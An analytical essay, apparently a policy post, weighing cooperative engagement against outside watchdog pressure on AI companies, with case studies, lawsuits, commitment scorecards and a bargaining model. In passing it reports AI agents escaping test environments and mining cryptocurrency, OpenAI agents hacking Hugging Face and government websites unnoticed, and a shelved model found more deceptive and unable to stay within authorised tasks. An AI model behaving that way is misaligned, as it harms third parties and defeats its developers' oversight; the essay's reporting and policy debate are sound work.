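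The group needs money to grow, but Johnston reported that some institutional funders found such adversarial work hard to support because of the reputational and legal risk. His largest institutional grant at that point was $31,000. Some donors see this reluctance as an opportunity. Stein-Perlman has recommended the group because its funding gap is small and it takes no industry money, although he thought a congressional campaign was a better use of a donation.

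Outsiders also make mistakes. A reader of the first AI Lab Watch scorecard objected that it described Meta as releasing all its models' weights (the files that let anyone run a model), when Meta had held back several image and video models for fear of deepfakes. That error was easy to correct from public information, but outsiders have more trouble telling whether a company that scores zero has no safety practices or just hasn't published them. Watchdogs can fairly reply that a low score gives a secretive company a reason to publish, but the score then measures openness as much as safety.

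The most divisive objection is that pressure alienates sympathetic insiders. Johnston listed as a real risk that his campaigns might polarise staff at AI companies and turn them off safety altogether. Some people who support both constructive engagement and outside pressure oppose nuisance lawsuits. They welcome protests and lobbying for a moratorium, but think that suing over side issues achieves little and persuades friendly employees that critics are acting in bad faith.

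Some evidence suggests that watchdogs get some of their best material from people who stay on good terms with AI companies. An anonymous comment on LessWrong compares two incidents in which AI agents escaped their test environments. Alibaba devoted a few sentences in a long research paper to a model that had allegedly broken out and begun mining cryptocurrency, and the public soon lost interest. OpenAI disclosed far more about its agents' hacking in July 2026. The commenter credits good people at OpenAI and the company's good relationship with METR and Redwood Research, and thinks the disclosure probably helped the case for a pause more than any direct advocacy had. The commenter admits that the OpenAI incident was probably bigger and that American and Chinese companies differ in how much they disclose.

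People who favour confrontation reply that this gives the companies all the power. If advocates will do anything to keep a relationship, a company can make sympathetic statements about extinction risk and change nothing. Animal welfare groups talk to companies and campaign against them at the same time, and the talks go better because the company knows what happens if they fail. I find this convincing about executives, who are used to bargaining, but less so about a junior safety researcher who reads that their employer is a menace and stops listening.

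Staying polite may not protect safety advocates much either. For *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, Johnston (2026) collected more than 10,000 Twitter posts from around the time of Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic. He sorted the attacks on safety advocates into nine types and found that they spiked immediately after the resignation. Many came from accounts with ties to the AI industry, its political groups or the White House, though others came from people with no known industry links. One of the nine types was criticism of METR, which works with the companies. Johnston is a target of this kind of criticism and not a neutral observer, but the attacks on METR suggest that opponents of regulation don't distinguish much between groups that work with AI companies and groups that pressure them from outside.

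### OpenAI's subpoenas

In 2025 OpenAI subpoenaed several of its nonprofit critics, including The Midas Project and Encode, while defending itself against a lawsuit by Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and now owns a competitor. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, said that Encode had supported Musk's side in court without fully disclosing its funding, and that OpenAI wanted to know whether competitors were behind its critics. Johnston said that The Midas Project had no money from Musk. He objected that OpenAI had asked for far more than a list of donors, including whom the group had spoken to about the restructuring. The critics saw the subpoenas as an attempt to silence them, as reflected in the title of the Future of Life Institute's podcast interview with Johnston, *Why OpenAI Is Trying to Silence Its Critics*.

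It is reasonable to ask who pays for a watchdog. When The Midas Project launched, a friendly reader complained that its website didn't name anyone involved and said that, for all anyone could tell, it might be a competitor of the company it was attacking. Johnston answered that nonprofits have to disclose their finances in annual filings, and that he wanted to protect contributors because the work could make powerful enemies. But finding out who funds a watchdog doesn't require a record of its private conversations with journalists and former employees. People who might have talked to a watchdog in confidence will hesitate if a company's lawyers can ask for their names.

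The subpoenas are weak evidence that pressure works, though some supporters take them as proof, reasoning that a company wouldn't bother with critics it could ignore. Lawyers in a large lawsuit seek documents from many people and groups, and OpenAI had reason to look for links to Musk whether or not the critics had influenced anything. The subpoenas do show that OpenAI had noticed these groups. They show more clearly how pressure can burden the groups that apply it, because answering a subpoena takes up a large part of a tiny organisation's time and very little of OpenAI's.

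### Asking a court to stop the companies

On 12 November 2026, the nonprofits Public Citizen, the Irreplaceable Education Fund, Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI unit in San Francisco Superior Court. Associated Press' *Advocacy groups sue Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX* (2026) reports that they want a judge to stop the companies from developing or deploying new models, which goes much further than asking a company to keep its promises. EconoTimes' *California Nonprofits Seek Court Limits on More Capable AI Systems* (2026) describes the target as more capable systems, and adds that the plaintiffs want to bar AI from autonomously conducting or directing research into such systems.

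The suit rests on California's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices and lets courts order a company to stop. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) lists the five practices that the plaintiffs call unlawful:

- letting AI systems improve themselves recursively
- trying to build AI that matches or surpasses human intelligence
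- putting advanced models into use despite the risk of catastrophe
- putting models into use that break into other people's computers
- putting models into use that could slip out of their developers' control

The plaintiffs also argue that the companies' conduct is a public nuisance. The hacking claim looks like the easiest to defend because breaking into computers is already illegal, although the plaintiffs would still need to show that the companies were responsible for the break-ins. The claim against building a superintelligence is much harder for a judge to accept, because no statute plainly forbids it.

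Much of the evidence comes from the defendants. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* opens with the July hacking incident, then turns to the executives' warnings. Dario Amodei put the chance of things going "really, really badly" at about 25%. Anthropic told prospective shareholders that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. A company that has said such things can't easily call the danger imaginary. But if plaintiffs can use every frank warning against the company that gave it, company lawyers will want fewer of them, which would hurt both strategies because they depend on companies being open about risk.

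Florida's Attorney General had already made a similar request, asking a judge in September to bar OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight. An OpenAI spokesperson said the company paused training its most capable models after the filing and wouldn't resume until it had more safeguards in place. The judge hadn't ruled on Florida's request by mid-November. As of 13 November, Bot Mutiny had found no ruling in the nonprofits' case and no response from any defendant.

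## What has changed company conduct

Engagement and watchdog pressure differ on three empirical questions: whether access to a company brings influence or only information, whether companies change course when their reputation suffers, and whether each strategy helps or hinders the other. Four decisions by OpenAI and Anthropic offer some evidence. In most of them, people pressed the company from outside while others argued inside, and the company gave its own account of its motives, so nobody can divide the credit exactly. But the order of events and what the company stood to lose make some explanations more likely than others.

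### OpenAI's exit agreements

Until 2024 OpenAI asked departing employees to sign an agreement never to criticise the company. If they refused, they could lose equity they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left that spring over safety concerns, refused. On 17 May 2024 the journalist Kelsey Piper described the terms in Vox. Altman apologised the next day, said he hadn't known about the threat to equity, and promised to fix it. Piper then published company documents that cast doubt on his account. Within a week of her first article, OpenAI was telling former employees that it would not hold them to the agreements.

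This is the clearest case of exposure changing an AI company's conduct. OpenAI had used the terms for years and dropped them within days of the exposure, without an order from a court or regulator. But the change cost OpenAI little money and didn't slow its research, so the case shows only that embarrassment can win concessions that are easy for a company to make. It is also unclear whether anyone inside OpenAI had already tried to remove the terms.

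The exposure depended on former OpenAI employees, since an outsider would never have seen the paperwork. The concession made later criticism easier because former employees could speak without risking their savings.

### Who controls OpenAI

In December 2024 OpenAI announced a plan for its nonprofit parent to give up control of the business. On 5 May 2025 it said the nonprofit would keep control. Between those announcements, Elon Musk was suing to stop the conversion, twelve former employees asked to give the court their views, and former staff and prominent researchers urged the attorneys general of California and Delaware, in an open letter, to step in. Bret Taylor, who chairs OpenAI's board, said the board decided after hearing from civic leaders and talking to the two attorneys general.

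Those two officials probably mattered most. They oversee charities in their states and could have challenged the plan in court, whereas the letter writers could only give them arguments and a reason to act. The officials' talks with OpenAI were private, so outsiders don't know what they demanded or how much they got. The value of the concession is also uncertain. Since the restructuring that October, the nonprofit has appointed the company's board but owned only about a quarter of its shares, and nobody has yet seen it overrule the business on a major safety question.

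### The model OpenAI shelved

On 28 September 2026, media reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model planned for release in October. According to Reuters, OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of company standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to its authorised tasks.

OpenAI's own staff ran the tests and acted on them, which looks like a success for insiders, but insiders had raised the alarm earlier that year without effect. In July, OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Months earlier, employees had warned managers that the company wasn't monitoring new models properly during testing. *The AI "owners" are in and out of control* (Görgen, 2026) cites a New York Times report that managers told them the tests had to move quickly to meet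 the release schedule. These employees had better access than any outside evaluator, but it didn't give them influence over the testing.

Insiders also miss problems. Görgen notes that OpenAI's agents accessed websites of the US Department of Commerce and the Securities and Exchange Commission without the company noticing. Researchers at Transluce, an independent lab, found the intrusions.

After the Hugging Face hack became public, OpenAI paused parts of its frontier development, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*. In September its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at maximum speed for much longer. Florida's Attorney General also went to court that month. The day after the news about GPT-6.1 Astra, Altman said on CNBC that pacing "includes sometimes not training a model",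 as Rugaber and colleagues reported.

Most likely, a public disaster made managers take seriously the kind of warning they had earlier dismissed. But the model may simply have done much worse in testing than its predecessors. Outsiders would need to compare its results with those of models that OpenAI did release to know which explanation is right. The commercial cost of not releasing it was modest either way, because OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

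### Anthropic's six-week delay

Anthropic's decision is even harder to credit to anyone. On 30 November Amodei announced that the company had postponed its next model's pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from enormous amounts of text, from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him as saying that Anthropic first wanted better alignment and better security around the model's weights, and that no incident or suspected incident had prompted the delay.

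There was plenty of pressure by then, much of it from employees. In July, 1,386 employees of frontier companies had signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to deliberately slow automated AI development. When Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science there, publicly agreed with him and put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade above 10%. METR's staff worked at Anthropic until late October, and four nonprofits sued the company in November. But Amodei had been calling for a slower pace himself, so he may not have needed the pressure.

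Anthropic's six-week delay looks likely to postpone dangerous AI by much less than six weeks, even though a campaign group that had demanded it could have claimed success. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial", since leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Eli Lifland works at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that Kokotajlo founded after leaving OpenAI. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026), he reports that the group's model puts the median postponement of dangerous capabilities at only two to three days, though he thinks this is slightly too low. Anthropic delayed one training run but continued its research, so it should start in January with better methods and make up much of the lost time.

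Amodei also announced that, as an experiment, Anthropic will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model for its own research into more capable models. Lifland estimates that keeping this up throughout the period when AI is speeding up AI research would delay the full automation of that research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, ran the same group's model and found that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. The estimates are broadly consistent, but they don't confirm each other because they come from the same model. Although shorter, the wait has a larger effect than the six-week delay because it applies again to every new model.

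So campaigners can win a dramatic concession and gain very little time. But the delay could still reduce risk considerably if Anthropic spends the six weeks making its next model much harder to steal, a benefit the two-to-three-day figure doesn't measure. One reader of StanislavKrym's post pointed out that the company is also moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to safety work, which may matter more than the delay. Outsiders will find it much harder to check whether the security or the alignment improved than to check that training started late.

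### Do companies keep voluntary promises?

Individual cases can mislead because people remember the dramatic ones. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) instead examined a whole set of promises in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* In 2023 and 2024, sixteen companies made eight commitments to the Biden White House, including to test models for dangers, protect model weights and report publicly on safety. The researchers broke these into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company has a programme to detect insider threats. Two of them independently scored every company on every indicator, using only what the companies had published by the end of 2024. They agreed on 76% of the 480 scores, and the whole team settled the rest.

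The average company met 53% of the indicators. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80% and Google with 77%. Meta got 67%, Nvidia 50% and Apple, which signed a year after the first group, 13%. The average for protecting model weights was only 17%, and eleven companies scored zero. (The paper also gives this average as 22.9%, but that can't be right if eleven companies got nothing and none got full marks.)

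Like AI Lab Watch's scores, these figures partly measure openness, and secrecy about security is often sensible. Some of the scores are also too generous. Fourteen companies got full marks for labelling AI-generated audio and images, many of them because they produced no such content. Wang and colleagues also gave Meta credit for protecting children because it partnered with child-safety groups, even though encryption on its platforms prevents it from detecting child sexual exploitation.

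A kept promise does not show that the promise changed a company's conduct. All sixteen companies reported what their models could do, which also helps advertise them. None met the indicator on helping citizens understand the technology. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association that publishes safety guidance, averaged 74%, against 41% for the rest. This gap does not prove that cooperation raises standards, because the forum's members are also the largest AI developers, with the most staff to write safety documents and the most scrutiny from critics.

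Companies have since shown that they can rewrite a promise instead of breaking it. When OpenAI revised its safety framework in April 2025, it said it might adjust its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. The following month, shortly before releasing the first model that had to meet its security standard, Anthropic narrowed the standard so that it no longer required protection against some sophisticated insiders. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its blanket promise to hold back training whenever its protections weren't ready, but nine months later it delayed training anyway. Companies' written rules are therefore an unreliable guide to what they will do, since they may weaken a commitment or act cautiously after dropping one.

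### The September 2026 accord

The newest promise is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a "morally binding" document that six companies signed that September. According to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, it calls for each company to have an outside auditor, a board committee, and an internal team that checks whether its controls work. It also calls for companies to make sure their models don't hack into other systems.

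The accord had no deadlines at first, but in early December the companies agreed on deadlines with the administration's AI task force, according to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*. Each company is to form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce a timeline for technical controls by 31 December. By 31 January 2027 it should have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it will aim to hold a board committee meeting to review compliance.

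Wang and colleagues had recommended making commitments precise and letting the public verify them. The deadlines help make the commitments precise, since anyone can ask on 1 January whether Meta has hired an auditor. The accord does much less to let the public verify them. It sets no date by which the auditors must finish, and Görgen points out that no public authority receives their reports or can punish a company that ignores them.

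Both strategies may have helped produce the accord. Amodei had already promised to let outside evaluators work inside Anthropic, and he notes that the accord advocated similar steps across the industry. This fits his theory that other companies follow a careful company's example, although the practice seems to have weakened as it spread, because he had promised evaluators access much like an employee's and the accord calls only for an auditor. Pressure explains the accord at least as well, since the signing followed months of hacking disclosures and the accord's language about hacking closely matches what had just gone wrong.

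The agreement may also have been easy to sign, since a company can comfortably accept a voluntary audit while opposing mandatory ones. Axios reported that New York Assemblymember Alex Bores has pointed to OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat mandatory third-party audits in states including Massachusetts.

### What happened with the eggs

The cage-free egg campaigns that inspired The Midas Project have a longer record. The Open Wing Alliance, a coalition of animal groups set up by The Humane League, reported in 2024 that companies had fulfilled 89% of the pledges due by the end of 2023. The coalition has an interest in reporting a high number, and the figure counts a small restaurant chain's pledge the same as a large supermarket chain's. Walmart fell behind its 2025 target, and Kroger replaced its target with a weaker one.

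Changes in how hens are housed are harder to dispute. About 12% of American laying hens lived outside cages in 2016, and about 40% did by 2024. Campaigns were not the only cause, because California, Massachusetts and other states also restricted the sale of eggs from caged hens. Still, the record shows that public pressure can win promises that companies mostly keep, at least when a pledge has a deadline, people can check it, and campaigners follow up after the deadline.

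There is some evidence on scorecards too. Ranking Digital Rights has graded technology and telecommunications companies on their respect for users' rights since 2015. Wang and colleagues describe a study by Kogen, who reviewed the group's internal documents and interviewed representatives of 11 companies and 14 civil society groups. Kogen found that the 2018 scorecard gave social movements clear and newsworthy material. That is a benefit, but it doesn't show that the companies treated users any better.

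### Radicals and moderates

A movement's more extreme groups can change how people see its moderate ones, which researchers call the radical flank effect. This can hurt the moderates if the public doesn't distinguish them from the extreme groups, or help them if they look reasonable by comparison.

In 2022, Brent Simpson, Robb Willer and Matthew Feinberg tested whether a radical group affects support for a moderate one. They ran two online experiments with 2,772 participants, one about animal rights and the other about climate change. Participants read about a moderate group, whose description stayed the same, and about a second group that was either moderate or radical. They supported the first group more when the second used radical tactics, such as destroying property, because the first group looked less extreme by comparison. Radical demands alone didn't have this effect.

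This result is encouraging for people who want both strategies, but it measures what members of the public think after reading short descriptions. An executive deciding whether to let evaluators in is in a very different position. The result also doesn't mean that violence would help AI safety, since the experiments didn't measure the arrests, crackdowns and lost allies that can follow. AI safety advocates may also find it harder to benefit from the contrast between METR and the protesters, because some of their opponents attack both.

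A simple model of bargaining fits companies better. The economist David Baron and two colleagues published a formal treatment of the idea in 2016. Suppose a cooperative group asks a company for a safety measure that costs $10 million. A confrontational group might run a campaign that would cost the company $50 million. The company expects a 40% chance of that campaign if it refuses the cooperative group, and a 10% chance if it agrees. Agreeing therefore saves it 30% of $50 million, or $15 million, which is more than the measure costs, so it agrees. In general the company agrees when

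c < (p − q) × H

where c is the cost of the measure, H is the damage from a campaign, and p and q are the chances of a campaign if the company refuses or agrees.

In this model, the confrontational group's threat helps the cooperative group only if the company can make an attack less likely by agreeing to a deal. If the confrontational group will attack whatever the company does, p equals q and the company has no reason to deal with anyone. Campaigners therefore have to be willing to stop when they get what they asked for, which is hard for a group that wants the company to shut down.

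In this model, the two strategies can also undermine each other. A company will look for the cheapest agreement that calms its critics. If a friendly evaluator will endorse a measure costing $1 million, and that endorsement is enough to end the campaign, the company has no reason to pay for the $10 million one. The cooperative group has then settled for less than the confrontational group's pressure could have won. This danger is more specific than the general drift toward the labs that Douglas describes, and the two groups could reduce it by agreeing beforehand on the least they would accept.

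### Why AI companies are harder to move

The AI industry differs from the egg industry in ways that mostly favour AI companies. Hundreds of businesses buy eggs, but only a handful of companies train frontier models, and a win against a small firm such as Cognition puts little pressure on OpenAI.

Competition also means that AI companies lose much more by making concessions. A restaurant that switches to cage-free eggs pays a little more for one ingredient. An AI company that slows down may lose its lead, its best researchers and the investment that depends on both. The employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* wrote that each company is under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. In the model, c is very large, so a campaign would have to threaten enormous damage to win any concession that significantly slowed a company down. This fits the four cases fairly well. OpenAI gave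 up its exit agreements after a few days of bad press, but kept the nonprofit in control only when two attorneys general were involved.

The hardest problem is seeing whether a company has done what it promised. An inspector can walk into a barn and see whether there are cages, but nobody outside Anthropic can see how well it guards its model weights, and a company's own researchers may not be sure whether a model is aligned. Campaigners who win a promise on such matters need someone with access to tell them whether the company kept it. An evaluator may need campaigners to make the company care about a bad result.
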